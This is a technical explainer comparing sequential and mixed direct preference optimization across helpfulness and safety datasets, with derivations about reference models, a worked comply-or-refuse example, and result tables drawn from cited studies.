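# Sequential versus mixed training on several preference datasets with direct preference optimization

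## Preference datasets, direct preference optimization and the two ways to combine objectives

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, one labeled as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to score well on it, while DPO trains the language model without a separate reward model.

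Developers usually want several qualities at once, but a given dataset's labels reward only some of them. A quality that a dataset's labels reward is called an objective. Suppose a team has one dataset whose annotators picked the more helpful response and another whose annotators picked the safer one, so the objectives are helpfulness and safety. The team can train on one dataset and then train the resulting model on the other, which is called sequential DPO, or it can pool the datasets and train once, which is called mixed DPO.

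### How DPO turns comparisons into a loss

Before DPO, developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good example responses. DPO then trains one copy of the SFT model and keeps another frozen as the reference model, against which it measures how far the trained copy has moved. Ideally, the SFT model also wrote the responses in the dataset. For one public dataset, Rafailov and colleagues had no such model, so they fine-tuned a base model on only the chosen responses as a stand-in.

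To get from labels to something trainable, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

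Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

RLHF estimates this reward and then looks for the model that maximises it, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A setting called beta (β) fixes the size of the penalty. The ideal solution to that problem has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

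Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The formula scales each of the reference model's probabilities up or down according to the reward, and the factor $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. The formula is hard to use directly because estimating $Z(x)$, which involves a sum over every possible response, takes a lot of computation.

The step that Rafailov and colleagues took was to run the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward second term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that involves only the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model:

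$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In the DPO loss, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. A response's implicit reward, $\hat r(y)$, is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The function σ converts this margin into a predicted probability that an annotator would pick the chosen response. The negative logarithm makes the loss larger when this probability is low, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset.

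Training starts with the model identical to the reference model, so every margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. In a made-up example, training then makes a chosen response 20 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of about 3) and the rejected response about a seventh as likely (a log-ratio of about −2). With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.5, the predicted probability is 62% and the loss is 0.47. With β at 0.3, the same movement gives a margin of 1.5, a predicted probability of 82% and a loss of 0.20. A higher β therefore holds the model closer to the reference by letting it fit the labels with less movement. The loss contains no separate penalty term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the constraint enters through the reference model itself. An early manual for a popular open-source implementation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range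 for β.

The loss also weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ of the negative margin. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore gets a large weight, while a pair with a margin of 3 gets about a tenth of its initial weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

Reward margins appear in many results on sequential training and are easy to misread. A margin of zero means no change relative to the reference model, which may already have strongly favoured the chosen response. A rising margin doesn't mean the chosen response has become more likely, either. According to Hugging Face's current manual, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely.

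### The two procedures, and which model is the reference

In mixed DPO, the developer pools the pairs, shuffles them and trains once on the loss above, with a single reference model. The loss is an average of the helpfulness loss and the safety loss, weighted by each dataset's share of the pairs, which is called the mixing ratio.

In sequential DPO, stage 1 might train a model on helpfulness pairs alone. Stage 2 then trains the resulting model on safety pairs alone, so nothing in its data rewards helpfulness any more. The stage 2 loss also needs a reference model, which can be either the original model or the output of stage 1. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) and *Sequential Preference Optimization* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) both use the output of stage 1. All margins then start from zero at each stage, and β restrains drift from the helpful model.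 If the original model is the reference instead, β restrains drift from a model without helpfulness training, and the changes made in stage 1 already count as drift when stage 2 begins.

Software defaults can determine which reference model is used in stage 2 without the developer noticing. According to Hugging Face's current manual, if the user supplies no reference model, the trainer uses the model as it stood before the current DPO run, which in stage 2 is the output of stage 1. For models trained with small add-on weights called adapters (explained below), an older version instead switched the adapter off to compute the reference probabilities, so the original model became the reference. To keep the stage 1 model as the reference, Hugging Face advised users either to merge the old adapter into the base weights first or to load it twice under different names. Two papers can therefore both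 report "DPO in two stages" even though their models were trained against different references, and not every paper specifies which reference was used.

Bhandari and colleagues trained stage 2 with the stage 1 model as the reference, but computed all reported margins against the fixed base model so that margins from different stages share one scale.

"Mixed" can also mean combining labels rather than pooling datasets. Lou and colleagues' DPO-Mix baseline merges two labels on each pair into a single ranking that puts harmlessness before helpfulness, and orders the responses at random when both are harmless. Random labels carry no information about helpfulness, so a poor result for DPO-Mix is weak evidence against pooling.

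### Four recurring datasets

Most of the experiments draw on the same few public datasets.

| Dataset | Labels from | Form of the labels | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness and harmlessness in separate collections with different prompts | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People working with AI | Two rankings of each pair | 166,800 pairs |
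| HelpSteer2 | At least three people per response | Five scores for each response | 10,681 pairs |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Four scores for each response | 63,967 prompts with four responses each |

HH-RLHF is the oldest. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to hold conversations with Anthropic's models. For the helpfulness set, workers sought help or advice and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness set, they red-teamed the models, trying to provoke harmful output, and picked the *more harmful* reply; training for harmlessness treats the other reply as chosen. Conversations therefore tend to become more helpful in the first set and more harmful in the second, and Bai and colleagues believed that this made it harder to train a model that was both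 helpful and harmless. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

*Leftover Lunch* (2023) lists the four subsets of the released data as one harmless set and three helpful ones. Pooling all four produces, by default, a mixture with about 27% harmlessness data. Using only the "base" subsets, with 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, gives a nearly even split.

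In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rank the same two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also collected a single overall preference that trades the two off. A detailed answer to a dangerous question can rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. In reinforcement-learning experiments, models trained on the separate rankings beat the original model more often than those trained on the single preference. For one model, the harmlessness win rate was 94.0% with the separate rankings and 88.6% with the single preference. The two methods also used different algorithms, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

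The HelpSteer2 dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) rates each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs, so researchers have to convert these ratings. Bhandari and colleagues did so for verbosity and coherence by keeping the pairs whose scores on that attribute differed by at least one point, which left only 2,229 and 1,878 training pairs respectively. The choice of attributes matters because correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, which makes the two nearly one objective, while verbosity correlates with helpfulness at only 0.06.

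Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* using GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They collected responses from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Bhandari and colleagues built 7,000 training pairs for instruction-following and 7,000 for honesty, and treated the two as compatible objectives.

Researchers still use these datasets despite their age. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains on HH-RLHF and a 10,000-example version of PKU-SafeRLHF.

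The important difference for comparing sequential and mixed training is between HH-RLHF and the other three datasets. HH-RLHF has different prompts for each objective. Bhandari and colleagues found under 1% overlap between the prompts in its two subsets, and no pair with opposite labels. In principle, a model can satisfy both objectives by responding one way to a request for a recipe and another way to a request for a weapon. In the other three datasets, annotators judged the same responses on several qualities, so the same pair can have opposite rankings under two objectives, and no model can fit both.

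How often the two rankings conflict depends on how researchers prepare the data. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) avoids the conflict by training only on benign PKU-SafeRLHF examples where the rankings agree, 6,226 from a release of 83,400. Lou and colleagues added refusals, which are perfectly harmless but useless, to increase the conflict. Bhandari and colleagues report no exact label reversals in their PKU-SafeRLHF splits. Studies that report results on PKU-SafeRLHF can therefore be testing quite different problems.

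### Reasons to train in stages or to pool

The usual argument for training in stages is that datasets arrive at different times. A team that has already trained a model for helpfulness and then receives a safety dataset can run one more stage instead of repeating the helpfulness training in a new mixed run. This saves training steps only when the earlier stage is already done. If both datasets are available from the start, two stages on 9,000 pairs each take about as many steps as one run on all 18,000.

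Developers sometimes have to train sequentially because companies that release models rarely release their preference data. Wang and colleagues note that Meta disclosed little about the data for Llama 2 beyond its use of over a million comparisons. A developer who builds on such a model has the weights but not the preference pairs, so any DPO they do is a later stage in a sequence the company started. This also applies to Bhandari and colleagues, whose "base" model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through Meta's alignment training.

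Training in stages also lets a developer test the model between stages and use a different β or learning rate for each objective. The main risk is forgetting, where performance on an earlier objective falls. Pooling the datasets keeps every objective in the training data until the end and needs only one run, one reference model and one set of hyperparameters, but the developer must have all the data available at once and choose a mixing ratio.

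### Adapters and judge models

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (16.8 million numbers), LoRA at rank 32 learns two thin matrices with 262,144 numbers in total and adds their product to the frozen matrix. Bhandari and colleagues trained 84 million parameters, about 1% of the model, on a single 48 GB graphics card. The resulting LoRA adapter is a small file that researchers can save after each stage and compare. Full fine-tuning can change the model more freely, and findings from adapters may not carry over to it.

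Many studies score results with a judge model, a strong language model such as GPT-4 that reads two systems' responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which one system beats the other. Because it depends on the opponent, win rates from papers with different baselines aren't comparable. Judge models also tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Lou and colleagues had GPT-4 score every pair in both orders and averaged the scores.

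Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against people's on summaries of forum posts. In the comparison between DPO and a standard reinforcement-learning method, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 67% to 70% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 65% of the time. But GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate of 47% when prompted only to choose the better summary and 54% when prompted to consider concision too, while the human raters gave it 58%. Gaps of a few points between two training procedures therefore deserve little weight when they come from a single judge prompt.

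## What each procedure would produce with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model

Sequential and mixed DPO can produce different models even under ideal conditions. This section assumes that each dataset holds unlimited labels for every pair of responses to its prompts and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that training continues until the loss stops falling, and that the language model can change its response to one prompt without changing its response to any other. The derivation and the comply-or-refuse example below are new calculations from the formula of Rafailov and colleagues.

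### Two stages add their rewards

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the hidden rewards behind the labels in the first and second datasets. Stage 1 ends at

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0 \exp(R_1/\beta)$$

where ∝ means "proportional to" and saves writing out the factor $Z(x)$. If stage 2 uses the stage 1 model as its reference, the same formula applies again with $\pi_1$ in the reference's place:

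$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1 \exp(R_2/\beta) \propto \pi_0 \exp\big((R_1+R_2)/\beta\big)$$

Training on the second dataset adds its reward to the first, which keeps its full weight. The sum is the same in either order, so training for helpfulness and then safety produces the same model as training for safety and then helpfulness. This holds even if the two datasets use different values of β, as long as each keeps its own value when the order changes. When the values differ, the dataset with the lower β has more influence on the final model.

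*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) states the one-step version of this result for iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on a single objective with the latest model as the reference. Lou and colleagues derived an ideal second stage with an extra $R_1$ term that protects the first objective. Setting that term's weight to zero gives the formula above. Changing the reference model doesn't limit what stage 2 can learn. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any reward relative to any given reference model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

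The result changes completely if stage 2 keeps the original model as its reference:

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_0 \exp(R_2/\beta)$$

$R_1$ no longer appears. Training still starts from the stage 1 model, but the starting point doesn't affect where the loss has its minimum. Wherever the second dataset has labels, the final model matches the one that DPO on that dataset alone would have produced.

A developer could also choose a reference between $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) derives the ideal model for a reinforcement-learning method that blends the original model and the current one, with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ on their log-probabilities. Using the same blend as the DPO reference, with $\pi_1$ as the current model, gives $\pi_0 \exp\big(((1-\alpha)R_1+R_2)/\beta\big)$. The second stage therefore discards a fraction $\alpha$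 of the first stage's reward.

Updating the reference between stages keeps the first reward but lets the model move further from the original, because β restrains drift only from the latest reference. If both datasets reward the same thing, two stages give $\pi_0\exp(2R/\beta)$, the same result as one stage with half the β. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved the general version in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, showing that $K$ exact rounds with an updated reference have an effective β of $\beta/K$. They derived it for a form of weighted supervised fine-tuning, but the ideal update has the same form as DPO's. To keep the model as close to the original after two stages as it would be after one, a developer can double β in both.

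### Mixing averages probabilities

Now pool two datasets that cover the same pairs. For one pair, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of labels in each dataset that favour response A, and let $w$ be the first dataset's share of the pool. The mixed loss for this pair depends only on the average of the two shares:

$$-\bar p \log \sigma(m) - (1-\bar p)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big), \qquad \bar p = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2$$

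Here $m$ is the reward margin of A over B. The slope of this loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m)-\bar p$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability $\sigma(m)$ equals the average $\bar p$. Mixed DPO therefore averages probabilities. Stages with a moving reference add log-odds instead, because the reward margin in each stage is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, comply and refuse, and the original model picks each half the time. With β set to 1, training the original model on one dataset with DPO makes it comply exactly as often as the labels favour complying. In the first case, 90% of the labels in dataset 1 and 40% in dataset 2 favour complying. In the second case, 90% of the labels in each dataset do.

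| Procedure | Chance of complying, labels at 0.9 and 0.4 | Chance of complying, labels at 0.9 and 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal mixture | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Two stages, moving reference | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Two stages, original model as reference | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The moving-reference figures are easiest to check with odds. Labels that favour complying with probability 0.9 give odds of 9 to 1, and labels at 0.4 give odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying these odds gives 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. When both datasets favour complying at 9 to 1, the product is 81 to 1, or 0.99, so the model favours complying more strongly than the labels in either dataset do.

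Staging and mixing give different results partly because staging constrains the model less tightly to the original, and partly because the two procedures combine labels differently. Doubling β in both stages removes the first cause. The staged model then complies with probability 0.90 when the datasets agree, the same as the mixture, but with probability 0.71 when they disagree, compared with 0.65 for the mixture. The remaining difference arises because staging adds log-odds, which gives more influence to the dataset with the more lopsided labels.

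At a more typical β of 0.1, all these log-odds grow tenfold. In the first case, the model trained on the mixture complies 99.8% of the time and the moving-reference model almost always, while the model trained in stages with the original reference complies 1.7% of the time. The choice of reference can therefore matter far more than whether the datasets are mixed or used in stages. Mixing and moving-reference stages always push a given pair in the same direction when the two datasets have equal shares, but they can differ otherwise. If dataset 1 makes up only a tenth of the pool, the average falls to 0.45 and training on the mixture favours refusing, but the ideal result of the two stages doesn't depend on the size of either dataset.

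All of this applies only to prompts that the datasets share. If they share none, a perfectly flexible model fits each dataset separately, and the mixing ratio changes each dataset's weight in the total loss but not where the minimum lies. The DPO loss covers only the pairs in the current dataset, so stage 2 doesn't push the model to change its responses to stage 1 prompts, even when the reference is the original model. With the same β throughout, all three procedures therefore give the same model on the prompts in the data. The helpfulness and harmlessness prompts in HH-RLHF barely overlap, so the ideal analysis predicts almost no difference between the procedures and almost no forgetting.

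### Experiments with fixed and moving references

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of reference model on a single objective, correct answers to maths problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model over several rounds, each with new prompts and fresh responses, using a version of DPO for conversations in which the model can run Python code.

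| Model | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| After one round | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| After all rounds, original model as reference | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| After all rounds, moving reference | 83.9% | 51.2% |

The first round is the same whether the reference is fixed or updated to the latest model, since the latest model is still the original one. Later rounds helped only when the reference was updated. This is consistent with the formulas, in which every round has the same ideal endpoint if the reference and reward stay the same. Xiong and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off, because a model that stays near its starting point may do better on tasks outside the training data. Their experiment has only one objective, so it tests the effect of a weaker constraint to stay near the original model, but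 not whether training on a new objective makes the model forget an earlier one.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports a similar contrast for personality traits such as misanthropy in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Traits grew over repeated cycles of DPO when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's model, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Each cycle used its starting model as the reference, so the comparison changed the starting point and the reference together. The results agree with the formulas but do not isolate the effect of the reference.

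A moving reference also preserves mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that noisy preferences in one round distort the reference for the next, and that these errors can grow over the rounds. In the ideal formula, an error in the estimate of $R_1$ stays in the final sum unless the stage 2 labels happen to oppose it. If the reference were the original model, stage 2 would erase the error along with everything else stage 1 taught about those pairs.

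### Pooled labels and the Borda count

When a prompt has only two possible responses, averaging the preference probabilities across datasets describes mixed DPO exactly. With three or more, the averaged probabilities may not fit any single set of rewards, in which case DPO learns the closest fit. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that one Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several.

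The form of that fit follows from a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. Pooling datasets creates hidden context because the model's input includes a prompt and two responses but not the criterion the annotator applied. Their example is HH-RLHF with its helpfulness and harmlessness labels combined.

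A single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled preference labels provably ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a label favours a response over the others. This holds if data are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random and the reward function can take any form. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO, where the Borda count determines which responses gain the most probability relative to the reference model. Their version of the count weights each rival response by how often it appears in the data.

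That weighting can have odd effects, as an example from Shirali and colleagues shows. They describe two equally large groups of annotators, who can here represent two datasets in an equal mixture.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward in group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward in group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward. DPO on the pooled labels ranks it above response 1 if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but below response 1 at 4%. The ranking changes even though the annotators' opinions don't, and more data wouldn't help. Sequential training with ideal stages and a moving reference avoids this problem because it fits each group's rewards separately and then adds them. The totals for responses 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 10 and 8, so response 2 gains the most however often response 3 appears.

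This gives training in stages a theoretical advantage. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward is the natural target when one model has to serve several groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons alone, however many there are. A developer with separate datasets also knows which criterion each label followed, which the pooled comparisons don't record. In the ideal case, two stages with a moving reference and a doubled β use this information to produce exactly the model that is optimal for the average reward.

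The average reward may still not be what the developer wants. Noisy labels imply small reward differences, so a dataset with noisy labels has little influence on the average, even if its objective is more important.

Pooling can, in theory, greatly reduce user satisfaction. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss as the ratio of users' average satisfaction under the best possible model to their average satisfaction under the trained one. In its analysis, DPO and RLHF have the same worst case. The ratio can grow exponentially with how decisively users choose between responses, and it has no upper limit for some ways of sampling pairs. These results cover the worst case over all possible populations of users, and don't predict the loss for a typical mixture of helpfulness and safety data.

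Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of pooling on HH-RLHF, using separate reward models rather than DPO. They tested how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into harmful behaviour. They also tested how often each reward model agreed with annotators about which response was more helpful.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
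| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but still preferred a quarter of the harmful responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count. That probably doesn't fully explain it, because a sufficiently flexible model could often infer the criterion from the prompt. Jailbreak prompts are also unlike most of the training data, so the result depends on how the model generalises.

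Some evidence suggests that their models did not fully infer the criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response rather than a single one. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness data and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness data, but only 53% when it was trained on both. Pooling the data added disagreement that the model could not explain from the text.

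### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formulas treat every prompt separately. Gölz and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is expressive enough to reach the best distribution of responses for each prompt on its own. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training it to refuse questions about explosives may also change how it answers chemistry homework. A moving reference offers limited protection because the DPO loss measures drift only on the pairs in the current dataset. If the homework questions were in stage 1 but not in stage 2, the stage 2 loss does not measure the damage to those answers.

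Real datasets also have few labels per pair, often just one. With a single label, 100% of the labels favour the chosen response, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. A perfectly flexible model trained indefinitely on such data would push every margin towards infinity, whatever the value of β. If two stages had opposite labels for the same pair, the second would completely override the first, even with a moving reference, so the order of training would matter a great deal.

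In practice, developers stop long before that. Xiong and colleagues trained for at most one pass through the data in each round, tested the model every 50 steps and usually found the best version between steps 150 and 600. The stopping point then affects how much of the second reward the model learns and, when the reference is the original model, how much of the first it keeps. In the comply-or-refuse example with labels at 0.9 and 0.4, the slope of the stage 2 loss starts at 0.5 with the original reference and at 0.1 with a moving one. Training with the original reference therefore pushes the model away from its stage 1 behaviour five times as hard at first, but a short second stage may leave part of that behaviour in place.

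Stage 1 also does not determine the probability of responses that appear in no pair. Suppose the model in the example could also give an evasive answer, which annotators never saw. Stage 1 fixes the ratio of complying to refusing at 9 to 1 but not the probability of evading. A model that complies 90% of the time and never evades has the same loss as one that complies 9% of the time and evades 90% of the time. A later stage could move the model from the first state to the second without changing any reward margin from stage 1. Shu and colleagues treat missing responses as a separate source of error in their weighted fine-tuning method, alongside limited samples, an inflexible model and incomplete optimisation. They point out that more passes through the same data cannot supply the missing responses.

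With a moving reference, an ideal second stage therefore weakens an earlier preference only where the new labels oppose it, as when the probability of complying falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Any other forgetting must come from shared weights, limited data, early stopping or responses missing from the pairs. Bhandari and colleagues observed forgetting on HH-RLHF with a moving reference but found no reversed labels there, so the ideal objective alone cannot explain that forgetting.

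## Mixed training and its sensitivity to the ratio of datasets

When the datasets share no prompts, the mixing ratio makes no difference for a perfectly flexible model, but it matters much more for real models. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) compares the two usual ways of drawing pairs from pooled datasets when training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. One draws pairs in proportion to each dataset's size, as happens when the developer just pools everything, and the other draws equally from each dataset.

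| Datasets | Sampling | Instruction-following (IFEval) | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) | Coding (MBPP) | Non-toxic responses (ToxiGen) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before DPO) | – | 35.3% | 8.6% | 49.9% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness, safety | By size | 41.2% | 6.9% | – | 99.99% |
| Helpfulness, safety | Equal | 44.2% | 15.5% | – | 99.93% |
| Helpfulness, coding, safety | By size | 38.6% | 11.3% | 50.0% | 99.91% |
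| Helpfulness, coding, safety | Equal | 47.5% | 11.8% | 27.7% | 99.99% |

Equal sampling more than doubled the AlpacaEval score with two datasets, but it nearly halved the coding score with three datasets that included a different helpfulness dataset, so neither sampling rule is a safe default.

### How the ratio affects training

The ratio determines how many pairs from each dataset the model trains on. In a run of 1,000 steps with 64 pairs per step, a dataset with a 10% share supplies 6,400 pairs. Corrado and colleagues showed that this number matters even when the loss is reweighted. They combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten coding datasets of 250 pairs each and compared two methods that favour whichever dataset is lagging. The first method drew equally from all eleven datasets and adjusted the weight of each dataset's loss. It used only about 1,136 safety pairs in one epoch, and the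 model's ToxiGen score peaked at 90%. The second method sampled the lagging dataset more often, and the model's score quickly reached almost 100%.

DPO gives less weight to pairs with larger margins, so a dataset's share of the gradient can differ from its share of the pairs. Suppose a model trained on an even mixture has reached a typical margin of 3 on safety pairs and 0.5 on helpfulness pairs. The weights are then 0.05 and 0.38, so safety makes up half of the pairs but only about 11% of the total weight. This limits an easy dataset's influence late in training, but by then the model has already learned that dataset.

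The ratio also matters when labels contradict each other, since mixed DPO follows the average label, which tends to match the larger dataset. Training on contradictory labels can also make the model much worse on both objectives. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports scores on examples where the helpfulness and honesty labels disagree. Ordinary DPO on both objectives lowered helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. Cancellation alone would not explain these drops, since equal and opposite labels should in theory leave the model unchanged. The paper attributes the damage to forcing contradictory signals through the same parameters. Giving each objective its own output layer on top of a shared network raised both scores slightly above their starting values.

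### Why refusals can dominate a mixture

Refusals of harmful requests are much alike and often begin with the same few words, while helpful answers vary widely by topic, for example between tax and poetry. Updates from refusal pairs therefore probably push the model in similar directions and add up, while updates from helpfulness pairs partly cancel. Moreover, if refusals appear in the data only as chosen responses, nothing in the loss directly penalizes refusing harmless requests.

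The results from Corrado and colleagues fit this account. In their main experiments, every model trained on a mixture with safety data scored at least 95.9% on ToxiGen, whatever the sampling method, while helpfulness and coding scores varied widely. Even in the test with eleven datasets, where safety data supplied only about one pair in eleven under equal sampling, the ToxiGen score reached 90%. DPO on safety data alone gave a ToxiGen score of 100% but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 8.6% to 6.7%.

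Training on refusals can also quickly make a model refuse harmless prompts. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models on refusals alone, using SFT rather than DPO. Three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 10, after at most 320 examples, and the other two did so by step 30.

But refusals don't always dominate, especially under DPO. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tried to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model to prefer refusals to its own harmful replies. In training, the model ranked nearly all pairs correctly, with an average margin of 1.03, but it then refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The implicit reward of the refusals had risen to 0.85, which at a β of 0.1 means that they had become roughly 5,000 times as likely as before. A response that was rare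 enough before training can still be rare after such an increase. Refusals may therefore dominate a DPO mixture only if the reference model already gives them a reasonable probability.

### The Cohere study

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere provide the clearest comparison of DPO mixtures for safety in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They started from a checkpoint of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model without safety training. Their general data came from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, translated from English. For the safety data, they used human-written attacks in several languages as seeds to generate new harmful prompts and safe responses.

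One study trained models on mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data, once with SFT and once with DPO, and tested the models in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. GPT-4 judged whether responses to harmful prompts were harmful, and compared responses to 200 general prompts with those of the original model.

| Safety data | Fall in harmful output, DPO | General win rate, DPO | Fall in harmful output, SFT | General win rate, SFT |
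| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 39.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| 15% | 54.7% | 71.0% | 56.6% | 67.4% |
| 100% | 68.2% | 75.0% | 64.4% | 64.8% |

Under SFT, more safety data made the model safer but less useful, as expected. This trade-off did not appear under DPO. The model trained only on safety data, with no general preference data, was both safer and more useful than the model trained on the 15% mixture.

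This is surprising, and the evidence for the general win rate is weaker than for safety. The four-point lead is about twice its standard error if the 1,200 comparisons (200 prompts in six languages) are treated as independent, but they aren't, because the prompts are translations of each other. Still, safety-only training had the higher win rate in every language except French. The general prompts also don't specifically test for over-refusal, so a model could refuse many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests without lowering its win rate much.

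Positive transfer, where training on one objective improves another, may explain this. The safety data contained full responses written for each prompt, and learning to prefer them may have improved the model's writing overall. Transfer clearly happened in the other direction, since general data alone cut harmful output by 39%. Whatever the cause, the 15% mixture did not produce the best results possible with this data under DPO. This matters because the study's main comparison uses that mixture as the baseline for merged models.

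### Combining the labels before training

Pooling helpfulness and safety data can also produce the opposite failure, a helpful but unsafe model. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) pooled 30,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback with 30,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It compared ordinary DPO with its own method, BFPO, and with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of rewarding ever larger ones.

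| Method and data | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Harmless responses to harmful prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| DPO, both | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both | 13.3% | 95.2% |

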